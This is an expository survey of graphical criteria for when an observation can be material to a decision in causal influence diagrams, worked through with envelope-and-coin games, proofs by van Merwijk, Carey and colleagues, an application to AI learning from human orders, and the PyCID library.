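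The example now adds two sealed envelopes, numbered 0 and 1. Each contains a card marked 0 or 1 with equal probability. U′ is the pair of cards, and W′ is a clue about them that the second player sees. The clue may depend on the number on the screen, and the outcome may depend on the cards, so the new arrows are U′ → W′, Z′ → W′, W′ → D′ and U′ → Y.

The screen now has the info path Z′ → W′ ← U′ → Y, which is active because the second player sees W′. The deletion procedure keeps every arrow in this diagram, including Z → D, so the theorem implies that the coin is material for the first player in some model. It is still not material for the first player in the copying model, because the second player can name the coin as before.

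### A model that works

Van Merwijk and colleagues solved the problem by giving the second player a reason to pass on what the first player did. In the envelope example, the first player's button determines which envelope the host opens, and the screen shows its number. The second player sees the card from that envelope but not the other card, then names an envelope and the card it contains. The team earns one point if the card is correct and another if the envelope's number matches the coin.

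If the first player sees the coin, the team can earn 2 points every time. The first player opens the envelope whose number matches the coin, and the second player names that envelope and reads out its card.

If the first player does not see the coin, suppose they always open envelope 0. When the coin shows 0, the second player names envelope 0 and its card, and the team earns 2. When the coin shows 1, the second player has two sensible options:

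- naming envelope 0 and its card, which earns 1 point for the card and none for the number;
- naming envelope 1 and guessing its card, which earns 1 point for the number and 0.5 on average for the card.

Guessing is better, so the team's best expected total is

½ · 2 + ½ · 1.5 = 1.75.

Always opening envelope 1 gives the same total, and choosing at random cannot give a higher one. The coin's value of information for the first player is therefore 2 − 1.75 = 0.25.

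How much the coin is worth depends on the points. If a correct card earned 3 points and the coin showed 1, guessing would earn 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, and reading out the card the second player had seen would earn 3. The best total would then be 3.5 without the coin and 4 with it, so the coin would be worth 0.5.

The proof requires only that the best total be below 2, and Carey and colleagues explain why it must be. The second player can earn the point for the card every time only by naming the open envelope, since the other card could be anything, and can earn the point for the number every time only if the named envelope matches the coin. A team that always earns 2 must therefore open the envelope that matches the coin, which the first player can't do reliably without seeing the coin.

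### Trees of paths

Van Merwijk and colleagues extend this construction to any number of decisions by defining a *system* for an arrow Z → D. A system consists of a control path from D to an outcome, an info path from Z to the same outcome, and, for each collider on the info path, a shortest directed path from that collider to D. Without these last paths, the agent would lack the observations it needs to use the info path.

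The game with the envelopes has two systems:

| | For the arrow Z → D | For the arrow Z′ → D′ |
|---|---|---|
| Control path | D → Z′ → D′ → Y | D′ → Y |
| Info path | Z → Y | Z′ → W′ ← U′ → Y |
| Path from the collider to the decision | none needed | W′ → D′ |

The first player's control path runs through Z′ → D′, so the second player needs a reason in the model to use Z′, which the system for Z′ → D′ provides. In general, we start by choosing a system for the arrow whose value we want to prove. Whenever a path in a system runs through an arrow into another decision, we choose a system for that arrow too, until every such arrow has one. The result is a *tree of systems*, with the original arrow's system at the root.

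Each system then gets its own small game. If the info path is a directed path from the observation to the outcome, its variables copy the observation, and the agent earns a point when its choice matches it. If the info path has colliders, the agent has to name a position in a hidden string of bits and the bit at that position. The string has one bit for each value the agent may have to pass on. In the envelope game, the second player has to pass on a 0 or a 1, so there are two cards.

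Suppose the info path has two colliders:

Z → W₁ ← U₁ → W₂ ← U₂ → Y.

Let U₁ and U₂ be random strings, and write U₁[Z] for the bit of U₁ at position Z. The first collider W₁ is U₁[Z], and the second is the exclusive-or of the two strings, position by position. An agent that sees Z, W₁ and W₂ can work out the bit of U₂ at position Z, because

W₁ ⊕ W₂[Z] = U₁[Z] ⊕ U₁[Z] ⊕ U₂[Z] = U₂[Z].

For example, let Z = 1, U₁ = 01 and U₂ = 11, with the positions numbered 0 and 1. Then W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 10. The bit of W₂ at position 1 is 0, so the agent can work out that U₂ has the bit 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 there. At position 0, the agent can tell from W₂ that the two strings differ, but it has no information about either bit, so it can only guess.

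In the single-decision construction, the agent had to name only the hidden bit. Here it also has to name the position, so the outcome can depend on whether an earlier decision's message arrived unchanged.

### Giving one variable several jobs

This construction is easiest when every variable has only one role in the tree. But a variable may lie on several paths that require it to take different values. Van Merwijk and colleagues handle this by copying variables, building a model of the enlarged diagram, and then merging the copies.

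In the paper's version of the relay, for example, the second player gets a single note W that contains the number of the open envelope and its card. The note depends on the first player's choice and on the cards, so the diagram has D → W ← U′ and W → D′ in place of the arrows through Z′ and W′. The note's info path, W ← U′ → Y, starts with an arrow into the note, but the construction needs a path that starts with an arrow out of it.

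We can replace the note with two copies, Z′ and W′. Each copy starts with all the note's arrows, and we add an arrow Z′ → W′. We then delete U′ → Z′ and D → W′, which the construction doesn't need. This gives the earlier diagram, with the info path Z′ → W′ ← U′ → Y. We can also split the outcome into Y₁, the point for the number, and Y₂, the point for the card.

We return to the original diagram by letting the note be the pair (Z′, W′) and letting Y be Y₁ + Y₂. The second player has the same information and the totals are the same in both diagrams, so the coin's value of information is still 0.25.

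Van Merwijk and colleagues call a map from the new diagram to the original an *ID homomorphism* if it has four properties:

1. It maps chance events to chance events, decisions to decisions and outcomes to outcomes.
2. Every arrow in the new diagram either corresponds to an arrow in the original or joins two copies of the same variable.
3. If the original has an arrow from a variable into a decision, the new diagram has an arrow from every copy of that variable into every copy of that decision.
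4. Any two copies of the same decision have an arrow between them.

The third and fourth properties ensure that policies in the two diagrams correspond one to one. A decision with two copies becomes a single choice of a pair of values, and the agent can coordinate the two values in either diagram.

The third property also forbids deleting arrows into decisions. Deleting an arrow into a chance event or an outcome is harmless, because a model of the original diagram can include the arrow but give it no effect. But an agent would not ignore a useful observation. For example, if we deleted Z → D′ from the first relay game, the coin would be worth 0.5 to the first player in the copying model. In the original diagram, the second player can see the coin, so it is worth zero to the first player in the same model.

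If a copy of Z is material for a copy of D in the new diagram, then Z is material for D in the original. Removing Z → D from the original diagram has the same effect as removing *all* the arrows from copies of Z to copies of D in the new one. This lowers the best expected outcome at least as much as removing only the arrow between the two copies for which Z is material, and removing that arrow already lowers it.

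Van Merwijk and colleagues prove that we can always reach a diagram whose tree is in *normal form*. Each variable has a single place in such a tree, except where paths have to meet, and every info path starts with an arrow out of the observation. Any arrow that touches the tree and leads into a chance event or an outcome lies on one of the tree's paths, except for arrows at the root observation and decision. Arrows into decisions stay even if they lie on none of these paths, because an ID homomorphism cannot delete them. The new diagram is soluble if the original is.

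### Working backwards through the tree

In the normal-form model, the root observation Z is a fair coin and D's task is to copy it. Every other decision in the tree must pass on the value of its observation and, if its info path has a collider, name the correct hidden bit. If all the decisions perform their tasks, the agent earns every point with certainty.

The proof considers the decisions from last to first. The last decision is guaranteed its point only if it performs its task, because the bit at every other position in its hidden string can only be guessed. The message from the decision before it therefore arrives unchanged, so that decision must also perform its task to guarantee its point. The same argument applies to each earlier decision, back to D, which must copy Z. D cannot do this without observing Z, because its other observations leave both sides of the coin equally likely.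 Removing the arrow therefore lowers the best expected outcome, so Z is material.

The appendix proves a slightly more general result. The tree can be attached to an existing model, with payoffs large enough to outweigh everything else in the model. Every optimal policy then follows a chosen deterministic rule at D, and that rule can be any function of Z.

Solubility ensures that the order of decisions is well defined. When a path in D's system runs through an arrow into another decision, that decision must be downstream of D. If it were upstream, its policy node would have an active path to the outcome D is meant to influence, and the diagram would be insoluble. Since each new system in the tree belongs to a later decision, the construction eventually ends, and the backward argument has a starting point.

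Solubility also prevents earlier decisions from leaking information. Suppose the first player can look inside both envelopes, which adds the arrow U′ → D. The players can then agree that the first player will open envelope 0 if the two cards are the same and envelope 1 if they differ. The second player sees one card and can work out the other from the choice of envelope. The team can now name the envelope that matches the coin, along with its card, and earn 2 points every time without the first player seeing the coin.

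The path Π → D ← U′ → Y is active given what the second player knows, so the new diagram is insoluble. The code shows that the coin is no longer valuable to the first player in this model, but it doesn't prove that the coin is worthless to them in every model of the diagram. The example also illustrates why we have to check solubility again after adding an arrow for a new observation.

### Learning from orders

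Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the criterion to an AI that receives orders from a human, a problem that Milli and colleagues had studied in 2017. At each step, the human orders an action and the AI decides what to do. The AI's reward depends on the human's preferences, which the AI cannot observe. The human's way of choosing orders is fixed in advance, so the orders are chance events.

The diagram covers two AI actions, D₁ and D₂, and the rewards that follow them, Y₂ and Y₃. The human's preferences are U, and the orders are Z₁ and Z₂. The AI sees only the current order when it acts. Each order has an info path through the preferences, such as Z₁ ← U → Y₂, and each action affects the state of the world and therefore the next reward. The deletion procedure keeps both orders. Van Merwijk and colleagues conclude that the orders can be material, which agrees with Milli and colleagues' claim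 that the AI can learn about its reward from them.

They reach the same conclusion for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the human's actions also change the state directly. This adds an arrow from each human action to the next state, but the info path through the preferences stays open. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had argued in 2016 that such an AI has an incentive to learn what the human wants.

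However, the theorem does not cover these diagrams if each state depends on the previous one, as it does in an ordinary Markov decision process. The rule for the first action then affects the last reward through

Π₁ → D₁ → *state after the first action* → *state after the second action* → Y₃,

and the AI observes neither state. The diagram is insoluble in this order, and it is also insoluble in the reverse order because the rule for the second action affects an outcome that the first action can influence.

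A simple model proves that the conclusion is still correct. Let U be a fair coin, let one order copy it, and let the state after the corresponding action copy that action. The next reward is 1 if this state matches U, and everything else is constant. The AI gets a reward of 1 if it sees the order and 0.5 on average if it does not. The same model works for either order, and for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning if the next state does not depend on the human's action.

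### The criterion in software

Van Merwijk and colleagues added the criterion to PyCID, an open-source Python library for causal influence diagrams. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version, whose graphical test worked only for single-decision diagrams. The user lists the arrows and specifies which variables are decisions and which are outcomes, and the library finds the variables that could be worth observing. If the user also supplies the possible values and probabilities, the library can find an optimal policy and calculate the value of information.

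In the example of the university that predicts applicants' grades, the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* package finds that the high school, the student's education and the true grade could each be worth observing. Race is not on this list because the high school is already an input to the model, which blocks the path from race to the grade. The overview of *PyCID*, now at version 0.8.2, still lists incentive analysis only for single-decision diagrams. Users whose diagrams have several decisions should therefore check which functions support them and whether the diagram is soluble.

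### Why the theorem leaves out remembered decisions

A diagram that meets the theorem's conditions may contain remembered decisions, but the arrow being tested must start at a chance event. The proof begins by making Z a fair coin. If Z were one of the agent's own decisions, the agent could choose the same value every time and would have nothing to remember.

Because of cases like the matching game, the deletion procedure is not complete for remembered decisions, so van Merwijk and colleagues exclude them.

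A test also cannot treat every remembered decision as immaterial, because some are material even in soluble diagrams. Suppose a commuter can use either of two car parks. Each morning a sign shows which one is cheaper (Z), and the commuter chooses where to park (D). In the evening, the commuter remembers where they parked but not what the sign showed, and chooses where to look for the car (D′). Parking in the cheaper car park earns one point (Y₁), and looking in the right car park earns another (Y₂). The diagram has Z → D, Z → Y₁, D → Y₁, D → D′, D → Y₂ and D′ → Y₂.

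This diagram is soluble because the evening decision affects only Y₂, and knowing D blocks every path from the morning's policy node to Y₂. If each car park is cheaper half the time, a commuter who remembers where the car is can earn 2 points every day. A commuter who forgets can always use the same car park, which earns 1.5 on average, or follow the sign and guess in the evening, which also earns 1.5. No policy does better without the memory, so remembering the decision adds 0.5 points a day on average.

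## 2024: when remembering a past decision pays

Van Merwijk and colleagues' theorem covers neither remembered decisions nor insoluble diagrams. Carey and colleagues studied both in a 2024 article in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They start with a small example in which an agent sees how a fair coin Z lands and makes a choice D. Later it makes a second choice, D′, when it remembers D but has forgotten the coin. The outcome Y is 1 if D′ matches the coin and 0 otherwise. The arrows are Z → D, D → D′, D′ → Y and Z → Y.

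Suppose D is the choice of a pocket for the agent's handkerchief. The pocket doesn't directly affect the outcome, but the agent can use it to record how the coin landed, choosing the left pocket for heads and the right for tails. If it later remembers the pocket, it knows how the coin landed and earns 1. If it forgets the pocket too, it has to guess and earns 0.5 on average. Remembering D is therefore worth 0.5. If Z is instead a six-sided die and there are still only two pockets, an agent that remembers the pocket can guess correctly for only two of the six faces. It then earns 1/3 on average, compared with 1/6 if it forgets.

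The diagram is insoluble. If D comes first in the order, the path Π → D ← Z → Y is active when the agent chooses D′, because it knows D but not the coin Z. If D′ comes first, Π′ → D′ → Y is active. In the story, a handkerchief in the left pocket doesn't help an agent that doesn't know its own earlier rule, because "left for heads" and "left for tails" are equally good codes as long as both decisions use the same one.

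For the same reason, single policy updating can fail here even with a random start. While D is random, the pocket carries no information, so every rule for D′ has an expected utility of 0.5, and the same is true of every rule for D while D′ is random. If the search keeps its current rule when rules tie, it stops at 0.5, and the computed value of the memory is zero.

No earlier test settled whether D can be material for D′ in this graph. The deletion procedure keeps the arrow D → D′, but it also keeps the useless arrow in the matching game. Lee and Bareinboim's Theorem 2 cannot be used to delete D → D′, because the path Π′ → D′ ← D ← Z → Y violates the theorem's first condition. This violation doesn't prove that the memory can matter, but the model with the fair coin does.

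A remembered decision has value only if it carries information about chance variables that the agent lacks at the later decision. Otherwise the agent could work out the earlier decision from its own rule.

Carey and colleagues also want to know when memories can matter because the answer bears on intention. By their account, an agent can intentionally manipulate a variable to bring about an outcome only if a directed path leads from one of its decisions through that variable to the outcome. Whenever this path enters another decision, it must do so from an observation that is material for that decision. Proving that a memory is worthless therefore rules out intentions that would depend on it.

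### Three conditions

The main result, Theorem 8, generalises the example. For an observation Z of a decision D, let K be the set of all decisions except Z, and all observations of those decisions except Z. If Z is a chance event, K contains all the decisions and all the other observations. If Z is a remembered decision, K also leaves out anything the agent observed only when making decision Z. As before, ⌈K⌉ is K together with the decisions it implies, and Π is the policy node of D.

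The theorem supposes that every decision D satisfies condition A, and that every observation Z of D satisfies conditions B and C.

A. *There is a directed path from D to Y.* The agent's choice can affect the outcome.

B. *D and its other observations do not d-separate Z from Y.* Z may be informative about the outcome even given the agent's choice and everything else it knows at D.

C. *⌈K⌉ does not d-separate Π from Y.* Z may be informative even to someone who knows all the other decisions, everything the agent observed when making them, and whatever follows from these under a deterministic policy.

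*Then, for every decision and each of its observations, some model that fits the diagram makes that observation material for that decision.*

Condition C requires an active path from the policy node Π to Y. K contains D and all of D's observations except Z, so any such path must start with Π → D ← Z. The condition therefore requires a path from Z to Y that nothing in ⌈K⌉ blocks.

The deletion procedure already checks conditions A and B. Condition C means that the first condition of Lee and Bareinboim's Theorem 2 fails even if we examine all the decisions together (other than Z, if Z is a decision) and keep all their observations except Z.

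### Checking the note to self

The diagram with the handkerchief has two observations, and both meet condition C:

| Observation | K | Active path |
|---|---|---|
| The coin Z, seen at D | D and D′ | Π → D ← Z → Y |
| The choice D, remembered at D′ | D′ | Π′ → D′ ← D ← Z → Y |

In the second row, D′ does not imply D, because D depends on the coin, which is not in K. Condition A holds because D → D′ → Y is a directed path. Condition B holds because the coin has the path Z → Y and the pocket has the path D ← Z → Y. The theorem therefore applies, and both observations can be material.

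If the arrow Z → D is missing, the agent observes nothing at D, so any set implies D. ⌈{D′}⌉ therefore contains D, which blocks the path from Π′, and condition C fails. Condition B also fails, because D′ blocks the only path from D to the outcome. In the matching game, D has its own arrow into Y, so condition B holds and only condition C fails.

Condition C also fails if the agent still remembers the coin at D′, because the coin is then in K and implies D. So Theorem 8 never applies to a diagram with no forgetting in which the agent remembers a decision. If we add the two points into one outcome, the theorem does apply to the commuter who looks for the car in the evening, because by then the commuter has forgotten the sign.

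More generally, condition C requires every remembered decision to have a private chance observation, meaning one that the agent doesn't observe at any other decision. If ⌈K⌉ contained everything the agent observed at the remembered decision, it would also contain that decision, which would then block every path. So at least one of the remembered decision's observations must lie outside ⌈K⌉. This observation can't be a decision, since K contains all the other decisions, and it can't be available at another decision, since K contains everything the agent observes there.

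### Starting from a chance event

The private observation also supplies the proof's randomness, because a remembered decision cannot serve as the fair coin that starts the 2022 proof.

If we add an arrow D → Y to the diagram with the handkerchief, there are two info paths from D to the outcome. If we build a model around D → Y, the natural choice is to reward the agent when D′ = D, which gives the matching game, where the memory has no value. If we build the model around D ← Z → Y instead, the agent receives a reward of 1 when D′ matches the coin, and the memory is worth 0.5 again.

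The proof therefore always uses an info path that starts at a remembered decision and first follows an arrow backwards to that decision's private chance observation. Condition C also holds for this arrow, so there is an active path from the chance observation to the outcome. Joining the arrow to this active path gives the info path.

In the version of the proof in the thesis, Carey lists all the paths that the model needs:

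- One control path, which starts at a chance event, runs through the observation and the decision in question, and continues to Y. If the observation is a remembered decision, the path starts at the private chance observation behind it.
- An info path for each decision on the control path. It starts at the observation through which the control path enters that decision.
- An auxiliary path for each collider on an info path, which follows the arrows from the collider to Y.

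For the remembered pocket, the control path is Z → D → D′ → Y. The info paths are Z → Y for the first decision and D ← Z → Y for the second. Neither has a collider, so there are no auxiliary paths.

This is simpler than the tree of systems in the 2022 proof, because the auxiliary paths run all the way to Y and only the decisions on the control path need info paths.

### Why exclusive-or fails

Info paths with colliders need a new construction, as another example from the article shows. Two players on a team both see a fair coin Z. A second fair coin U is hidden, and a clue W depends on both coins. The first player sees the clue and chooses D. The second player sees D but not the clue, and chooses D′. The outcome Y depends on D′ and U. The arrows are Z → W, U → W, Z → D, W → D, Z → D′, D → D′, U → Y and D′ → Y.

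We want to know whether the coin Z can be material for the second player. Its info path is Z → W ← U → Y, and all three conditions of Theorem 8 hold. In the construction for single decisions, the clue is W = Z ⊕ U and the team earns 1 if D′ = U. The first player is supposed to pass on the clue so that the second can combine it with the coin to find U.

But the first player also sees the coin, so they can work out U and send U instead, and the second player only has to repeat it. The team earns 1 every time whether or not the second player sees Z, so seeing Z has no value for the second player in this model.

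This could not happen in a soluble diagram, because the second player would have to see the clue too. Here the second player sees only the first player's decision, and one bit is enough to pass on the answer.

### Two envelopes and one bit

Carey and colleagues repair the model by making the answer two bits long while the message is only one bit. In terms of the relay game's two envelopes, the hidden variable U is now a pair of cards, each marked 0 or 1 with equal probability, in envelopes numbered 0 and 1. The host opens the envelope whose number matches the coin Z and shows its card W to the first player, who then signals 0 or 1 to the second. The second player names an envelope and a card. The team earns 1 if the named envelope contains the named card, and 0 otherwise.

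If the second player sees the coin, the team always earns 1. The first player signals the card, and the second player names the open envelope and that card.

If the second player does not see the coin, the first player would like to report both the coin and the card. These have four equally probable combinations, but there are only two signals. For each signal, the second player has one answer ready, for example "envelope 0, card 1". An answer is certain to be right only if it names the open envelope and its card, so two answers can cover only two of the four combinations. In the other two cases, the team can do no better than bet on the closed envelope, which is right half the time. The best average is

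(1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75.

The team can reach this average if the second player always names envelope 0 and the first player signals that envelope's card whenever the envelope is open. When it isn't open, the first player can signal anything. The coin is therefore worth 0.25 to the second player.

The value depends on how many signals the first player has:

| Signals | Best average with the coin | Best average without it | Value of the coin |
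|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a single signal, the second player learns nothing about the cards, so knowing which envelope is open doesn't help. With four signals, the first player can report both the card and the coin. Knowing the coin's result therefore helps the second player only if there are enough signals to report the card but too few to report the coin as well.

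No arrow runs from Z to the outcome, so the host cannot check whether the players named the open envelope. Carey and colleagues call an answer *compatible* if it is right about the cards, and *consistent* if it also names the open envelope. The players earn their point for any compatible answer, but to earn it every time, they have to give consistent ones. Suppose envelope 0 is open and contains a 0, and the players answer "envelope 1, card 1". If envelope 1 contains a 1, they earn the point by luck. If it had contained a 0, they would have seen the same things, given the same answer and earned nothing.

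### A model for the other arrow

In this game the coin doesn't help the *first* player, who only has to repeat the card. But Theorem 8 also covers the arrow Z → D, so there must be another model in which the first player needs the coin.

Suppose each envelope contains a red card and a blue card, each marked 0 or 1 at random. The clue W now shows the first player the red card from the envelope whose number matches the coin, and the blue cards from both envelopes. The first player can send one of four signals. The second player sees the coin and the signal, then picks an envelope and guesses the numbers on both of its cards. The team earns a point for each correct guess.

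If the first player sees the coin, they send the red card and the blue card from the matching envelope, and the team earns 2. If the first player doesn't see the coin, they don't know which blue card to send. They can send the red card and the blue card from envelope 0, which earns 2 when the coin shows 0. When it shows 1, the second player names envelope 1, gets the red card right and guesses the blue one, for an average of 1.5. The team then averages 1.75, and no other code does better, so letting the first player see the coin raises the team's average by 0.25.

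The effect is stronger with longer strings. With a thousand envelopes, a number from 0 to 999 would replace the coin. A first player without that number would have a thousand blue cards to choose from and could report only one.

### Longer chains

An info path can have several colliders, for example

Z → W₁ ← U₁ → W₂ ← U₂ → Y.

In the 2022 construction, W₂ showed a whole string. That is too much information for the new proof, because another decision might extract something from the string and pass it on. Carey and colleagues therefore let every collider show a single bit. They read each hidden string as a binary number that gives a position in the next string.

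Suppose Z is a single bit. Then U₁ needs two bits, one for each value of Z. U₁ has four possible values, so U₂ needs four bits. Let Z = 1, U₁ = 01 and U₂ = 0100, with positions numbered from 0. W₁ is the bit of U₁ at position 1, which is 1. The string 01 is the number 1 in binary, so W₂ is the bit of U₂ at position 1, which is also 1. The agent's answer consists of Z, W₁ and W₂, so here it is 1, 1, 1. The outcome depends on U₂ but not on the earlier strings, so the answer earns the point if it is consistent with U₂ and *some* choice of earlier strings.

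An agent that gives a wrong value for Z, W₁ or W₂ may still earn the point by luck. To show that it cannot be lucky every time, the proof constructs other hidden strings that would produce the same observations. The proof puts the observed bit in the observed position of the next string and fills every other position with the opposite of the bit in the agent's answer. Then no choice of earlier strings explains the answer. Since these strings have positive probability, the agent sometimes loses the point.

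### Putting the model together

In the general model, a random string of k bits enters at the start of the control path, and the variables along the path pass it on. The agent can earn one point for each info path. If an info path has no collider, the agent earns the point when the strings that arrive at Y along the control path and the info path match. If it has colliders, the answer must be compatible with the last hidden string. A variable that lies on several paths has a separate component for each, so the model doesn't need to split it into copies and merge them again.

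If every decision passes on what it should, the agent is certain to earn all the points, so an optimal policy must never risk losing a point.

Suppose the agent no longer observes Z at D. If the control path continues from D to a chance event or directly to Y, D has to reproduce all k bits of Z. The agent's other observations might carry some of these bits, just as the first player could report the coin when there were four signals, but condition C limits how many. An info path is active even when we know everything the agent observes at the other decisions, so these observations can lie on the path only at colliders, where they show one bit. If k is large enough, the other observations have fewer than 2ᵏ possible combinations of values. A deterministic rule cannot produce 2ᵏ different strings from fewer than 2ᵏ inputs, so the agent sometimes gets Z wrong.

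If the control path runs from D directly into another decision, the task can be like the blue cards example. The agent sees a long string at D and must pick out the bit at position Z. Without Z, the agent would have to fit the whole string into a choice that can hold only a small part of it.

Both arguments are about deterministic policies, but Lee and Bareinboim had proved that random policies can do no better. The point the agent loses therefore lowers the best expected outcome, so Z is material.

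### How long the strings get

Let b be the largest number of observations at any decision, and c the largest number of chosen paths through any variable. Carey and colleagues choose the smallest k for which

2ᵏ > (k + c) · b · c.

For b = c = 2, four bits are too few, since 16 is less than 6 · 4 = 24. Five are enough, since 32 is more than 7 · 4 = 28.

This formula gives values that are too small for parts of the proof. One step assumes that k is larger than bc, but for b = c = 3 the formula gives 7, while bc is 9. Another step, the one for long strings at D, compares the number of possible strings with the number of ways to respond to them. A string of 2ᵏ bits has 2^(2ᵏ) possible values. The agent has up to 2^(k+c) choices at D, and it can make a different one for each of up to 2^(bc) combinations of its other observations. To be sure that it treats two different strings alike, we need

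2ᵏ > (k + c) · 2^(bc).

This inequality also makes k larger than bc. The model does not limit the length of the strings, so the theorem still holds with the larger k.

| b | c | k from the original formula | k from the stricter formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 21 |

These are only the lengths of the first string. The next one needs a bit for each possible value of the first, so it has at least 2ᵏ bits, and each further string is exponentially longer than the one before. With k = 5, the first hidden string has 32 bits, the second has 2³² bits (about half a gigabyte), and the length of the third is a number with about 1.3 billion digits. With k = 8, the second hidden string has about 10⁷⁷ bits.

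Many diagrams have much smaller models than the general recipe produces. In the game with one card per envelope, a one-bit coin and two cards were enough, whereas the recipe would use at least 32 envelopes and a coin with at least 32 sides. The models that prove the theorem may not correspond to any real decision problem, so the theorem shows that materiality is possible but doesn't establish that it is common.

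### Which diagrams qualify

Theorem 8 requires condition C for every observation in the diagram, even if we are interested in only one. The proof needs this because a message from one decision may have to pass through others, and the agent needs a reason to pass it on at each of them. The conclusion then holds for every observation, though each may need a different model.

An unrelated part of the diagram can therefore prevent the theorem from applying. Suppose the agent with the handkerchief also plays the matching game, and one outcome combines the results of both. The remembered choice in the matching game fails condition C, so the theorem does not apply to the combined diagram. The pocket is still worth remembering in some models, such as those in which the matching game adds nothing to the outcome. In this example, the problem is easily fixed by using Lee and Bareinboim's test to delete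 the useless arrow. The remaining diagram meets all three conditions.

Deleting a useless arrow doesn't always help. In the relay game, the team earns one point for naming the envelope that matches the coin and another for naming the card inside it. If the first player can look inside both envelopes, the screen's info path runs through cards the player observes, so condition C fails. The players can then use the choice of envelope as a code for both cards, and the first player doesn't need the coin.

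But that code no longer works with four envelopes and a four-sided die in place of the coin. A first player who cannot see the die has to choose an envelope based on the four cards alone. The second player then sees one of four numbers and one of two cards. That makes eight combinations, while the four cards have 16, so at least two sets of cards look the same to the second player. These sets differ in at least one envelope, and when the die shows that envelope's number, the second player cannot be sure of naming its card, so the team sometimes loses a point. A first player who sees the die can have the matching envelope opened, and the team then always earns 2. The die is therefore material for the first player, even though the diagram fails condition C.

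## Since 2024: what still blocks a complete test

An arrow from an observation to a decision is in the undecided region if Lee and Bareinboim's Theorem 2 does not justify deleting it and Theorem 8 does not prove that it matters in some model. Most such arrows are in insoluble diagrams, because the 2022 theorem settles every chance observation in a soluble one. In the relay game with four envelopes, Theorem 8 doesn't apply to the die, and showing that the die is material took a model built by hand.

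Some cases in this region are easy. In one, the agent puts a handkerchief in one of two pockets (D) to record a coin toss Z for a later guess (D′), and a teammate who also sees the coin makes a choice D″ that can affect the outcome. Theorem 8 does not apply, because it requires every remembered decision to have a private chance observation, and the teammate sees the coin too. But remembering the pocket is still worth 0.5 in a model where the outcome does not depend on the teammate's choice. Theorem 2 therefore cannot delete the memory arrow, because it never deletes an arrow that is material in some model.

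### Deleting and testing again

Deleting a useless arrow and testing again let Theorem 8 apply when the agent with the handkerchief also played the matching game. Theorem 8 still does not apply to the diagram with the teammate, because every arrow into a decision there is material in some model, so none can be deleted. For example, the teammate's view of the coin is worth 0.5 if the team earns a point when the teammate names the correct side.

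A positive answer after a deletion may not hold for the original diagram. Suppose the agent sees the coin at both decisions and remembers the pocket. The memory of the pocket is useless while the agent can see the coin, so we delete its arrow. In the smaller diagram, hiding the coin at D′ lowers the best expected outcome from 1 to 0.5. In the original diagram, hiding the coin doesn't lower it, because the agent can use its memory of the pocket instead.

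The coin's arrow into D′ can still be material in the original diagram, but we need another model to prove it. If we replace the coin with a six-sided die and keep the two pockets, hiding the die's result at D′ lowers the best expected outcome from 1 to 1/3. In general, when a model proves materiality in a reduced diagram, we have to check it again with the deleted arrows restored.

### Paths from a failed ordering

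Theorem 2 has three conditions on the order of the variables, followed by a check that the values needed for each decision can be worked out at that decision. Lemma 26 in the article by Carey and colleagues is a step towards proving the theorem complete. It covers diagrams in which no order satisfies all three conditions.

The lemma assumes that every decision can affect the outcome and that no observation is nonrequisite. Choose an observation Z, and examine a set of decisions that includes every decision that sees Z. Keep all their other observations and fix only Z. If no order satisfies the three conditions, there is a target, either the outcome Y or one of the kept observations, with two paths leading to it:

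- an info path from Z, which is active given the examined decisions, the kept observations and everything they imply;
- a control path from one of the examined decisions.

The proof starts by drawing a new graph in which each observation has an arrow to the examined decisions that see it, and each examined decision has an arrow to everything downstream of it. This graph has no cycles because the original has none, so we can list its variables in an order that follows the arrows. Such an order satisfies the third condition. We also put Z as late as possible, so that only variables downstream of Z in the new graph come after it.

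By assumption, this order must violate one of the other two conditions. If it violates the first, there is an active path from Z to Y, and the examined decisions already have control paths to Y. If it violates the second, there is an active path from Z to a kept observation that comes after Z in the order. Since only variables downstream of Z come after it, some decision that has Z as an observation can influence that kept observation, which gives the control path.

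When the target is an observation rather than the outcome, the paths show only that Z is informative about something a decision can influence. To show why the target itself is useful, one applies the lemma again with the target in place of Z. Carey describes repeating this until the paths reach Y. The proof is stuck at the last step, which is to turn these paths into a model in which the agent needs Z.

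### A coin that leaks

One of the examples in Carey's thesis works as another game with envelopes. Two players on a team both see a fair coin Z. Envelopes 0 and 1 each contain a card marked 0 or 1 at random, and the first player has looked at both cards (U). The first player sends a signal D. The second player sees the signal and a display W, then names an envelope and a card (D′). The display can depend on the coin and the signal, and the outcome can depend on the cards, the display and the second player's answer. The arrows are:

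- Z → D and U → D, into the signal;
- Z → W and D → W, into the display;
- Z → D′, D → D′ and W → D′, into the answer;
- U → Y, W → Y and D′ → Y, into the outcome.

We want to know whether the coin can be material for the second player. Theorem 8 does not apply, because the only info path that avoids W is Z → D ← U → Y, and the first player observes U. The conditions of Theorem 2 conflict if we examine both decisions. The third condition requires Z to come before D, because the first player sees the coin, and D to come before W, because the display is downstream of the signal. The second condition then requires W to be independent of Z given what comes earlier, but there is an arrow Z → W. Lemma 26 then gives the info path Z → W and the control path D → W.

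In an obvious model, each path serves a purpose. The first player's signal has two parts, the card in the envelope that matches the coin and the coin's value. The display shows the coin value given in the signal next to the actual value. The team earns one point if the second player names a card correctly and another if the two displayed values agree.

The team can earn 2 points every time without the second player seeing the coin, because the signal and the display each already contain the result. Observing the coin therefore has no value to the second player in this model.

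The repair is to hide the coin from the second player's other observations. The signal now has only two possible values, so it can report a card but not the coin as well. The display shows the coin correctly 99% of the time and the opposite side 1% of the time. The team earns 10 points if the second player names a card correctly, and 1 point if the number of the named envelope matches the display. The main policies earn:

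| Second player's policy | Points for the card | Point for the display | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the coin and names the envelope that matches it | 10 | 0.99 | 10.99 |
| Does not see the coin and follows the display | 9.95 | 1 | 10.95 |
| Does not see the coin and always names envelope 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |

In the first two rows, the first player signals the card in the envelope that matches the coin. When the display is wrong, a second player who follows the display names the other envelope, and the signalled card is right for that envelope only half the time. This lowers the average score by 10 · 0.01 · 0.5 = 0.05 points. In the last row, the first player always signals the card in envelope 0.

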